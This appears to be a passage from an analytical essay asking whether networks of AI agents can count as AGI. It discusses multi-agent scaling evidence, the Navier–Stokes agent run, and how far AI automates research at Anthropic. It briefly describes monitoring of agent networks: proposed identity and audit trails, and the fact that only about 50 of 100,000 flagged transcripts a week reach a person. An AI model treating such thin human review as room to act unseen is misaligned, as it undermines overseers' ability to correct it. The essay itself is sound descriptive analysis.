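A new model has a release date and a set of test scores. A patchwork AGI might have neither, and Tomašev and colleagues think it could go unrecognised for a while. The main sign they propose is that a network routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, in enough areas of thought to count as general. In practice they would monitor:

- the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete
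- the rate at which new collaborations produce new kinds of ability
- the pattern of communication between agents, in case stable and tightly connected clusters form, which they call "intelligence cores".

Routing alone might never produce the main sign, which is that a network solves tasks none of its members could. In the finance department, each of the ten tasks had an agent that could do it, so the network did them all without showing this sign. A network with a perfect router and a specialist for every human task wouldn't show it either, but would be AGI by Tomašev and colleagues' definition, which is about what the system can do. Perhaps they meant only that no single agent could solve the whole range of tasks, in which case routing would be enough. The difference matters because a collection of specialists is much easier to build than a group that can do things none of its members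 can.

Of the three things to monitor, the difficulty of tasks is the easiest to measure, because a tester can give the same tasks to the group and to each member separately. The speed at which new kinds of ability appear is harder to measure, because the tester would have to decide what counts as a new kind. Stable, tightly connected clusters of agents are weak evidence without the other two, because they show only that some agents communicate a great deal with each other. Agents sending each other spam would also form such a cluster.

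Outsiders would also need to know which agents had worked together. Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to have a permanent cryptographic identity linked to a legal owner, and to leave a tamper-proof record of its actions, so that an investigator could trace who delegated what to whom. This would help assign blame as well as measure ability, but nothing like it exists on the necessary scale. *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* adds that people can copy or forge identifiers, and that watching every interaction may cost too much.

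Even so, testing only individual agents could miss the effects of coordination. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that the economic effects of AI depend on agents' skills and on thresholds in how well the agents coordinate. Legg's 2007 formula can score a group of coordinating agents, since a router with three agents behind it would count as one agent. But the score can't show how much the coordination contributed.

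### The social account of intelligence

Tomašev and colleagues think that general intelligence could belong to a network. In their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the stronger claim that human intelligence is already collective. They call the idea of a single godlike machine "almost certainly wrong".

Much of their case is historical. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social life, not from better individual brains. Among primates, intelligence rose with the size of the social group, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then put knowledge into institutions that could plan further ahead than any of their members. In their view, LLMs continue this sequence because they learn from the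 written record of it.

Their most vivid example is a Sumerian scribe who kept accounts of grain without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They call the accounting system "functionally more intelligent than he was". But the system could only keep track of grain, while the scribe could also raise children, settle an argument and tell a joke, so he seems well ahead in *general* intelligence.

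The historical argument also conflates where an ability comes from with who has it. Nobody learns a language alone, but a sailor stranded on an island still knows the language she grew up with. Evans and colleagues make a good case that human intelligence developed through society and that people would achieve little without it, but it doesn't follow that a person cut off from society has no intelligence of her own.

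They also find a society inside individual models. Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others had studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that reason in writing before they answer. The reasoning often resembled a conversation between several people who questioned and corrected each other. The researchers prompted the models to do more of this and showed that it helped explain their accuracy on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way, and conversational reasoning became more common even when researchers rewarded models only for correct answers.

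This is good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but it is less useful for deciding what to test. If one model can conduct the whole argument, a test of that model will measure the benefit, and there is no need to judge a network.

Evans and colleagues expect agents to do something similar on a larger scale. An agent with a difficult problem could make copies of itself, give each copy part of the work and merge the results. A copy that got stuck could make further copies. They also expect these groups to need institutions comparable to a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles that different people can fill. They therefore want researchers to put as much effort into designing these institutions as into designing the agents.

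Bratton and Agüera y Arcas returned to the subject in September 2026 with James Manyika, who runs research at Google. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026), they suggest that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents" that can do more together than any one model. They wrote the paper for the DeepMind Institute, a platform for debate about AGI that Google had just launched.

Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, highlights their remark that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude". They mean that what looks like one agent is a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools that changes to suit the situation. They attribute much of the intelligence to the rules, procedures and feedback that connect the parts, and think a good arrangement of models can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, accepts that this explains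 performance but insists that a named person must still be responsible for the whole system.

An assembly whose members change is also awkward to test. Suppose a company's network fails an exam on the company's accounts, brings in a new tax agent and passes the next day. It is unclear whether the network improved or a different network took the exam. Forbidding any change would be too strict, since a company that hires a tax adviser is still the same company. But a test should at least record which members joined and whether the network found them by itself.

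The essay is hard to reconcile with Agüera y Arcas's statement to Musser that AGI came with the first LLMs. If AGI has existed for years, it can't still be on its way through societies of agents. Agüera y Arcas may use the word more strictly in the essay, or the co-authors may disagree. Harvard Gazette's *artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) attributes to him a definition of intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future, but this doesn't help much, because a single model and a network could both have that ability to some degree.

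The institute's launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, according to Infobae's *Google lanza el Instituto DeepMind para debatir sobre el futuro* (2026). Google presents the essays as their authors' own views, so the difference in emphasis doesn't make company policy inconsistent. The two views may also be compatible, since a network could in principle be the system with those abilities.

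The social account can be extended to systems that contain no AI. *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports that the economist Glen Weyl considers corporations, democracies and religions already superintelligent, because they can do things that people cannot do alone. He may be right about what they can do, but if a medieval church counts as superintelligent, a system-level criterion for *artificial* general intelligence also needs a condition about how much of the work the machines do.

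### Five criteria for a network

A personal essay on distributed AI offers a more explicit standard, with five criteria for general intelligence in a network. The essayist describes what the network must do but doesn't design an exam. The last column of this table gives one possible test for each:

| Criterion | What the network must do | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Keep long-term goals when sessions end or parts restart, without people constantly restating them | Restart agents at random for a month and count how often someone has to restate the goal |
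| Changing roles | Reassign work when conditions change | Remove the agent that handles invoices and see whether others take over |
| New tools | Find, evaluate and adopt tools that nobody built in | Set a job that requires an unfamiliar program |
| Error correction | Notice failures, find their causes and change strategy | Plant errors and count how many the network finds and stops repeating |
| Transfer | Solve problems beyond what anyone designed or trained its parts to do | Set a new kind of problem, chosen after the network is complete |

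Persistence is the easiest of these criteria to measure, but it proves the least. A standing order at a bank pays the rent every month, however often the bank's computers restart. The test would have to use a goal that requires judgement, such as keeping a difficult supplier happy.

Changing roles is also fairly easy to measure, because logs can record which agent did what. Understanding AI describes how OpenAI's agents now create their own structures to suit the task. If the agents are all copies of one model, though, a change of role may require only a new instruction. A tester should also check that the work improves, since agents can change roles without doing better work.

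The criterion for new tools is difficult mostly because it is hard to define. A model may have read a program's manual during training, and finding a tool in a directory is a smaller achievement than working out that such a tool must exist. Fable 5.2 probably met this criterion with Mollick's keyboard, but it was working as a single agent. Of the five criteria, only changing roles clearly requires more than one agent, so the other four could be used equally well to test a single agent.

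Error correction can be measured in a closed environment, where the tester planted the errors and knows how many there are. In an open environment, nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. For example, a log of the errors that Luna itself noticed would not have included its confusion about the electrical cover.

Transfer matters most for generality and is the hardest to measure. The tester needs to know what every part of the network learned in training, and some of those parts may belong to different companies. A network can also appear to transfer when it is using a program built for the task. For example, a network of accounting agents could solve a chess problem by calling a chess program. The essayist would not count this, because the network must go beyond what anyone designed any single member to do, and the chess program was designed to play chess.

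A network could probably meet all five criteria and still not be generally intelligent. The criteria don't specify how many kinds of task the network must do, how well it must do them or which humans it should match. An excellent accounting network might keep its goals, swap roles, adopt new software, correct its mistakes and handle an unfamiliar kind of tax, but be unable to do an unrelated task such as planning a holiday.

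The essayist thinks that AGI may already exist in distributed form and that networks seem to meet several of the criteria. The direct evidence is thin. It includes Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages and form communities, which the essayist treats as suggestive, not as proof. Much of the argument rests on historical comparisons with Roman administration, the East India Company, stock markets and the internet, all of which achieved things that no participant could have planned or carried out alone.

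But the essayist concedes that those systems consisted of people, who were already generally intelligent, so the comparisons can't show that narrower AI agents would achieve the same. The concession also applies to Evans and colleagues' scribe.

Anyone who argues from the history of human institutions that a network of today's agents is AGI faces a dilemma. If the agents are generally intelligent, as Chen and colleagues believe LLMs are, the comparison with institutions is a good one, but AGI already exists in a single model and the network isn't needed to establish it. If they aren't, the comparison is much weaker. Current agents are probably somewhere in between, broader than a chess program but less reliable than a human official, so history gives the argument some support, but it is hard to know how much.

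A different reply is that brains are intelligent even though no single nerve cell is, so general intelligence can arise from parts that lack it. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years to arrange those cells, and the example doesn't show that a router and a few communication protocols can arrange parts well enough.

The essayist proposes some results that would count against the claim. One is that networks cannot complete projects that last several weeks, cross several fields and require them to find and adopt new tools. Another is that people have to correct the network by hand more than once per hour of work, in which case the essayist would attribute the intelligence to the people. These are the most testable parts of the proposal, but the limit on corrections is generous. A network that needed correction every two hours would pass, even though people would have corrected it about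 80 times in 160 hours of work.

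## Whether a system that includes people can count as AGI

Many of the systems that accomplish the most with AI also include people. A finance department might consist of three AI agents and a director who approves the figures. If an assessor counts the director as part of the system, the system's abilities include hers, which seems to make general intelligence too easy to achieve.

### The objection from old firms

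Critics of sociotechnical criteria can argue as follows:

1. Anyone who applies a sociotechnical criterion counts people as parts of the system and judges only what the whole can do.
2. A large firm can do more than any individual, across a wide range of tasks.
3. Large firms existed before computers.
4. So some systems with no AI in them meet the criterion.
5. A criterion that such systems can meet does not detect artificial intelligence.

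The East India Company is a good test case. London merchants founded it in 1600 to trade in spices. At its height it governed hundreds of millions of people and had an army of 260,000, about twice the size of the British Army. Nobody in the Company could have done this alone, and probably nobody understood all of it.

The Company would also do fairly well on the five criteria for a network. It pursued profit for more than two centuries, through generations of staff. It moved from buying pepper to collecting taxes, a change its founders had not planned, and it adopted new tools such as the telegraph. Its error correction was worse, as the famines under its rule suggest. But its staff included surveyors, surgeons, translators and, for 35 years, the philosopher John Stuart Mill, so it could have attempted almost any exam.

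The second premise is stronger than the objection requires. If people count as parts, a bookkeeper with an abacus is a system that can do everything a person can. An obvious answer is to require that a system achieve more than any individual can, and the Company's size matters only because it lets the Company meet that requirement too.

Someone could accept the conclusion and say that AGI has existed since at least 1600. Firms are artificial in the sense that people create them, and Glen Weyl already considers corporations superintelligent. But on that view, the announcements of 2026 were not news.

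The difficulty arises only when a patchwork AGI includes people as well as AI agents, as Tomašev and colleagues think it may. They concede that human participation "arguably" trivializes the idea, because AGI might be easy to achieve with a person in the loop.

### Limiting what people may do

They respond by limiting the role of people. A network would still qualify as AGI, in what they call a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work, while people did only physical work or narrow, specialised tasks. The East India Company fails this condition because people did everything. A network that hired a courier to fetch a receipt from somebody's car would satisfy it.

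The exemption for physical work is easy to defend because "Levels of AGI" covers only non-physical tasks. A network of agents that does all the thinking and pays people to carry boxes could therefore have every ability the definition requires. But those people don't affect the verdict, so the assessor might as well judge the agents alone.

Specialised tasks are a bigger problem. Suppose an accounting network sends 100 questions a day to 100 different experts. One expert spots a forged invoice, and another recognises that a supplier's email is sarcastic. Each question is narrow, but together the experts supply most of the judgement, and a fairly simple program could send out the questions. A sensible limit would therefore have to cover the total amount of human help, but Tomašev and colleagues don't suggest what that limit should be.

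It can also be unclear who sets the objectives. At Andon Market, Luna chose the stock and hired the staff, but Andon Labs told it to make a profit. If that instruction counts as setting the objective, almost no commercial system could qualify, because owners always want something from their systems. If a system only has to set smaller objectives, Luna already meets this part of the condition.

*AI as social technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that organisations ever divide the work so neatly. It draws on Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and the study of organisations. Simon thought that officials at every level have to balance aims that can't be measured on a common scale, and revise those aims as they go. During the Second World War, for example, America's War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones.

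A person with an apparently narrow job in a network of agents might be setting the network's goals. The East India Company is an extreme example of this in a human organization. Its officials in India could start wars and negotiate treaties, and years might pass before the directors in London held them to account.

### Removing the machines or the people

Another reply is to test what the people and the AI can each do without the other. The East India Company had no AI, and it could have done nothing without its people. By this test, machines correctly get no credit for the Company's achievements.

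The test fails when a system needs both its people and its AI agents. Suppose a finance department's agents match 50,000 payments to invoices every night, and only the director knows what the unusual payments were for. The accounts would never be finished without the agents and would be wrong without the director, so each seems to deserve all the credit for completing them correctly.

The same thing happens in milder cases. Suppose the people alone could do 40 units of work and the AI alone could do 30, but together they do 100. Removing the AI loses 60 units, and removing the people loses 70. These losses add up to 130 rather than 100 because both include the 30 units that come from cooperation.

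In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total. One imagines the parts joining one at a time, credits each with what it adds when it joins, and averages over all the possible orders:

| Order of joining | Credit to people | Credit to AI |
|---|---|---|
| People first | 40 | 60 |
| AI first | 70 | 30 |
| **Average (the Shapley value)** | **55** | **45** |

If v stands for the work that a given combination can do, the people's share is:

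½ × [v(people) + v(both) − v(AI)] = ½ × (40 + 100 − 30) = 55

In other words, each side keeps what it could have done alone, and they split the extra 30 equally.

The shares now add up to 100, but the Shapley value measures how much the result depends on each part, and a part can be indispensable without being intelligent. The AI's share therefore doesn't mean that it supplied 45% of the intelligence. If neither the person nor the AI could do anything alone, each would get 50, even if the person only typed a password. By the same method, the East India Company's ships would get half the credit for its overseas trade, because that trade required both ships and people.

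The shares also depend on how the assessor counts the parts. If the accounts require the agents, the director and an outside auditor, and nothing can be produced without all three, each gets a one-third share. The two people then have a combined share of two-thirds, but they would have half if the assessor counted them as one part.

In practice, the numbers are hard to obtain because a firm that loses a machine it has relied on for years is in a different position from one that never had it. A modern bank would stop working within hours without computers, but banks in 1900 managed with clerks.

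The most useful number in the example for the dispute over AGI is 30, which is what the AI can do alone. An assessor can measure this only by testing the AI without the people, and sociotechnical criteria were supposed to make such tests unnecessary.

### Accepting that firms are intelligent agents

One can also accept that the East India Company was an intelligent agent and deny that this is absurd. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that groups such as firms can be agents. Tomašev and colleagues cite them for the idea that a group can have beliefs and motives distinct from those of its members.

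This sounds mysterious, but it can happen through ordinary voting. Suppose a trading company will open a new post only if the harbour is safe, the local ruler consents and people there want to buy its goods. Its three directors disagree about the facts:

| | Safe harbour? | Ruler consents? | Buyers? | Open the post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
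| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

If the directors vote on the post itself, they reject it unanimously. But if the company has a rule of voting on each condition and following the results, it opens the post and so acts on a set of judgements that no director holds.

Whether the company believes those judgements is debatable. Farrell and Shalizi think that bureaucracies and markets lack anything one could reasonably call intentionality, the capacity to have beliefs and aims about the world, and that people merely talk about such institutions as if they were agents. That seems right about markets, which have no procedure for reaching a joint decision, but less obviously right about a company that has opened a post, sent staff there and made plans that depend on it.

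The dispute about AGI doesn't depend on whether firms are agents. Even if they are, the East India Company meets the criterion without containing any AI. Anyone who wants the criterion to detect AI must add a condition about the machines, which means going back to limiting the people's role or measuring the machines' contribution.

Group agency would matter more if a firm had no human members. Tomašev and colleagues mention "fully automated firms" as one form a group of AI agents could take. If such a firm counted as a single agent, it would be artificial in the sense relevant to AGI.

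### An AI laboratory in 2026

Anthropic is a useful real example because it has published figures on how much of its work its AI does. Before its planned stock market listing, it told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution" or disclose how much of the code is used without human changes. The figures come from internal records that no outsider has verified, and they also help Anthropic advertise the coding agent it sells.

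Even if the 90% figure is right, it measures who wrote the code, not who decided what it should do. Typists once produced nearly all of a company's letters, but managers dictated them. Claude does far more than a typist, since engineers increasingly direct and review its work instead of writing each line, but readers could not infer this from the percentage alone.

People can also easily mistake a share of code for a share of staff. According to one report, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. In the summer, a widely shared post claimed that 80% of the company's engineers had "moved to agents", which State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traced to that report.

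Anthropic's figures on research come closer to measuring who is in charge. They use a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each one. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives Anthropic's results for August, which work out roughly as follows:

| Level | How people and AI divide the task | Share of Anthropic's AI research |
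|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | A person does most of it, with some help from AI or none | Under 10% |
| 3. Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions | About 65% |
| 4. Leads | AI does most of it from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| 5. Autonomous | AI does all of it with little or no human involvement | None |

The statement that Claude "leads" 26% of the research means that Claude does most of a task after someone asks for it, and a person then approves the result. The word could easily mislead, because a junior accountant who prepares a company's annual accounts after a one-line email would also "lead" in this sense without running the company.

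The ratings also depend on judgement, as Epoch AI admits about its own. Anthropic based its figures on Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Still, rating errors alone are unlikely to explain the rise in Claude's share from below 1% in February to 26%.

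Anthropic clearly fails Tomašev and colleagues' condition. People at the company choose the objectives and the agents do tasks for them, which is nearly the reverse of what the condition requires. But Anthropic might pass a test that instead limited how often people intervene. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August, and that Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than a billion of their decisions. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and only about 50 of those reached a person. Engineers also review finished work, but people could watch only a tiny fraction of the steps.

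The removal test gives a clear answer only when the people are removed. Anthropic could not build its next model without its people, because no AI system can yet design and develop its own successor, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges. METR, which had access to the company's internal data, reached a similar conclusion in November. According to a summary by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself.

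It is harder to estimate what Anthropic would lose without Claude. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Hiring may explain some of that, since the company grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. McCandlish accepts that AI is speeding up the research but finds it hard to say by how much. Code per engineer has increased 45-fold while the pace of progress has roughly doubled, so the amount of code is a poor guide to how much Claude contributes.

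The cost of Claude's work also doesn't show whether the people working with it are still needed. Since April, the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, has exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding shares, according to an Anthropic filing covered in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. A hospital can likewise spend more on drugs than on doctors and still need the doctors to prescribe them.

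If firms are intelligent agents, Anthropic presumably became one soon after its founding in 2021, before Claude existed. A test for group agency would therefore have the same result for the company then and now, and wouldn't measure the change in how much of the work its machines do.

### Is the intelligence still human?

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that a large model is a new way for people to use what other people have learned, not an intelligent agent. On this view, Claude would get no credit for intelligence, however much of the work it did.

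"Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies" compares large models to libraries and print, which pass information on, and to markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganise it. A manufacturer can tell from the price of tin that it has become scarce, without knowing why. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter draws indirectly on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and on the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

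Farrell and colleagues argue that these technologies work only because people have abilities that the technologies lack. People act on a changing world, revise their ideas as they gather evidence, and think of new goals. Somebody has to make a discovery before a book can pass it on. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system might have these abilities one day, but they don't expect larger versions of current models to acquire them.

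On this view, the objection from old firms also applies to models, because neither the East India Company nor Claude is a mind, and both process information people produced, for purposes people chose.

The view is plausible for much of the code at Anthropic, which probably resembles code that human programmers had already published. It is less plausible for the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, since no earlier text contained the answer. The model that found the proof relied on generations of human mathematics, but any mathematician would too, and nobody credits her proofs to her teachers. Learning from other people therefore doesn't distinguish a technology from an intelligent agent.

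Farrell and colleagues think models lack the ability to revise ideas in the light of evidence. That claim is weaker than it was in March 2025, because Astra needed a modest version of this ability to succeed on ARC-AGI-3. Their argument about goals is more convincing, because people at Anthropic still decide which problems matter. But the comparison with a library is less apt now that Claude can complete most of a research task from a general request, which a library catalogue can't do.

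Their account also predicts that models should be least reliable in situations that were rare in the training data or are entirely new, because developers train them to do well on average. This fits agents' poor results on work specific to one organisation, such as Epoch AI's, but fits less well with Astra's success at unfamiliar games.

James Evans, one of the 2025 article's four authors, later co-wrote the essay that predicts an intelligence explosion through societies of agents. The two positions overlap, since the 2025 article had already suggested building "society-like" groups of models that debate each other to combine the different human perspectives they contain. The later essay treats the agents as participants in the society, not just as a means for people to learn from one another.

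## What groups of AI agents add to a single agent

Researchers can measure how much better agents do together than alone without deciding whether a group of agents counts as one mind. A group can finish sooner, make more attempts, or combine different skills and information. Only combining skills or information clearly gives a group an ability that none of its members has. The most impressive examples mix all three effects, so people can easily credit teamwork for gains that came from speed or extra attempts.

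### Finishing sooner

Suppose an accounting agent needs 100 hours to match a year's payments to invoices. If the work divides perfectly, 100 copies can finish it in an hour. One agent could do the same work given enough time, but if the accounts are due tomorrow, only the group can meet the deadline.

Most work doesn't divide perfectly, because agents duplicate each other's efforts or have to wait for each other's results. Economists describe this with a number, λ (lambda), where n workers progress n^λ times as fast as one. Toby Ord of Oxford University estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, about the same as for human teams, according to Understanding AI. At those values, 100 agents would finish a job 10 to 25 times as fast as one agent, but use 4 to 10 times as much labour.

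Anthropic tested groups of up to 100 agents for the system card of Claude Opus 5.5, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. Going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement. Adding more agents beyond ten mostly made the group faster. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up given more time.

### Making more attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

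P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here (1 − p) is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n attempts fail. If an agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 100 independent attempts have a 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% chance of solving it at least once, and 500 attempts have a chance of over 99%. The agents don't need to communicate, and one agent that started afresh 100 times would have the same chance of success as 100 agents but would take longer.

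Copies of one model are rarely independent, however, because they tend to fail in the same way. In the extreme case, a model with a 1% success rate always solves the same one problem in a hundred and never solves the others. A hundred copies would still solve only that 1%. In a milder case, half the problems are impossible for the model and it has a 2% chance on each of the rest. Its average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each problem would solve only 43% of them, and no number of attempts could solve more than half.

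Someone or something also has to recognise the right answer. If 100 agents return 100 answers, only one of them right, and nobody can tell which, picking one at random brings the chance of success back to 1%. Even a good checker may not be enough. One that accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones would accept the right answer from those 100 and, on average, about one wrong one. Mathematicians have a great advantage here because they can check formal proofs with software such as Lean.

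A group without a checker can vote, which works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Lecture slides from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026) give the example of Minerva, an older Google model. Taking the most common of Minerva's answers raised its score on a set of competition problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the score stopped improving before 100 answers.

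### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is the best-known achievement of a large group of agents. The problem is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that two of these problems had been solved. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how they then set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. The agents ran on an unreleased model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group.

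Agents first succeeded on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and showed that the equations can break down. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of about 10,000 agents working at once showed that a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. Astra spent another 17 hours formalising and checking the proof in Lean.

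People guided the groups as well as setting the problem. They asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group received this help. During the run, they also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions seem fair, since the agents found the proof and people decided where to concentrate the effort.

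The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would take one agent about a century at the same speed. They sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens, so they did most of their writing in private unless their messages were very long. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

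OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent or a smaller group. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that testing this would have been too expensive. He gave less than 10% of the credit to the use of many agents and most of it to the new model. His estimate is more believable because he has an incentive to overstate the value of his own speciality. The Euler result also supports him, because it took 100 agents 50 hours, which is less than 1% of the agent-hours spent on Navier–Stokes.

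The run is therefore strong evidence of what the new model can do with a lot of computing power. But nobody knows what one agent would have achieved with more time, so the run only weakly supports the claim that a group can do what none of its members could.

### Do the gains flatten?

Naam accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but argues that they add much less to the difficulty of the problems AI can solve. He distinguishes several ways in which returns can diminish:

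| Pattern | What more agents achieve |
|---|---|
| Linear | Twice as many agents produce twice the result |
| Power law | Doubling the result takes 4 times as many agents if the exponent is 0.5, 32 times if it is 0.2 and 1,024 times if it is 0.1 |
| Logarithmic | Each tenfold increase adds the same amount, such as five points on a test |
| Worse than logarithmic | Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and the gains may stop |

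Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams fits the last two rows. If so, even a billion copies of today's models might not make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. Some forecasts of runaway AI progress assume much better returns. For example, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes AI software improve about 2.6 times as fast. With Ord's values of λ, doubling the number of agents would make the work only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

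Naam also points out that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. The gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because experiments need computer hardware as well as agents, and the company may have spent many of the tokens on other work.

The results for Opus 5.5 and for an experiment called the Flag Game fit Naam's argument better. In the game, each agent sees one part of a hidden flag, and the group has to work out the country by talking. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports that average accuracy peaked at 16 agents and then fell. A larger group sees more of the flag, but its members also give each other more reasons to believe wrong answers. For instance, an agent that sees only a red stripe can argue plausibly for dozens of countries.

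*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software development, where agents used the fewest tokens each in groups of about eight. This finding is useful for limiting token costs, but it doesn't show whether a larger group could complete harder projects.

The effect of adding agents also depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, keeping the tools, prompts and computing power the same. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* explains that in one kind, the agents worked separately and combined their results only at the end. The other kinds were centralised, decentralised or a mixture. According to the newsletter article *Adaptive Agentic Scaling Framework (AASF)*,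 groups did up to 81% better than one agent on easily divided financial tasks, but 39–70% worse on a planning task that required strict step-by-step reasoning.

### Comparisons at equal computing power

Many studies that find groups perform better compare several agents with a single model that gives one quick answer. The group uses far more computation, so it might perform better even if its members gained nothing from exchanging messages.

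Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies to separate these effects. One of them, by Choi and colleagues, is especially clear because it recorded what five agents thought before they debated. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer from one agent | 67.0% |
| Five agents debate | 71.5% |
| Five agents vote without debating | 74.7% |

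The agents would have scored about three points higher if they had voted on their first answers without debating, although debate seems to add 4.5 points compared with a single answer.

Across the nine studies, groups of agents beat a single quick answer in 123 comparisons that also included a vote among independent answers. The vote did at least as well as the group in 53 of these. The exact proportion means little because the studies are not a random sample, and six of them were sceptical audits. But beating a single quick answer is clearly too easy a test of whether a group adds anything.

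In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and five kinds of group the same total number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that required linking several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and a debating group averaged 38.0%. The single agent also matched or beat the groups at larger token budgets. With 100 tokens, the debating group led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because 100 tokens were too few for useful reasoning.

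They also give a mathematical reason to favour the single agent. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that agents in a group write after reading C. Then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I is the amount of information one thing carries about another, so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the original text. Similarly, a director can't learn more about a ledger from a bookkeeper's summary than from the ledger itself.

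This assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it reads. Tran and Kiela expect groups to catch up when the text is long or full of distractions, because real models overlook things. The inequality also leaves out the work of reasoning. The axioms of mathematics already determined the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, but finding the proof still took a vast amount of work.

Groups have a better chance when each member knows something the others don't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, which had to choose between four candidates. The evidence that all five could see favoured the wrong candidate, while the evidence split between them favoured the right one. Debate produced the right choice 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote that used almost as many tokens. Debate therefore seemed to help, but random guessing would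 have scored 25%, and one agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%. The group did badly partly because its members shared too little of their private evidence. They mentioned all of it in only 6% of cases.

Agents that received irrelevant messages, taken from other questions, scored 24.8%, so the relevant messages may have done harm by spreading the popular wrong answer. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, where every agent had the same evidence, debating agents ended up unanimous and wrong 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five agents that answered separately. Holme (2026), in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, objects that people who expect superintelligence from societies of agents forget that groups can be collectively stupid. These results are a good example of collective stupidity, although a small model may be much worse at working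 with others than the best models of 2026.

### Replies to Naam

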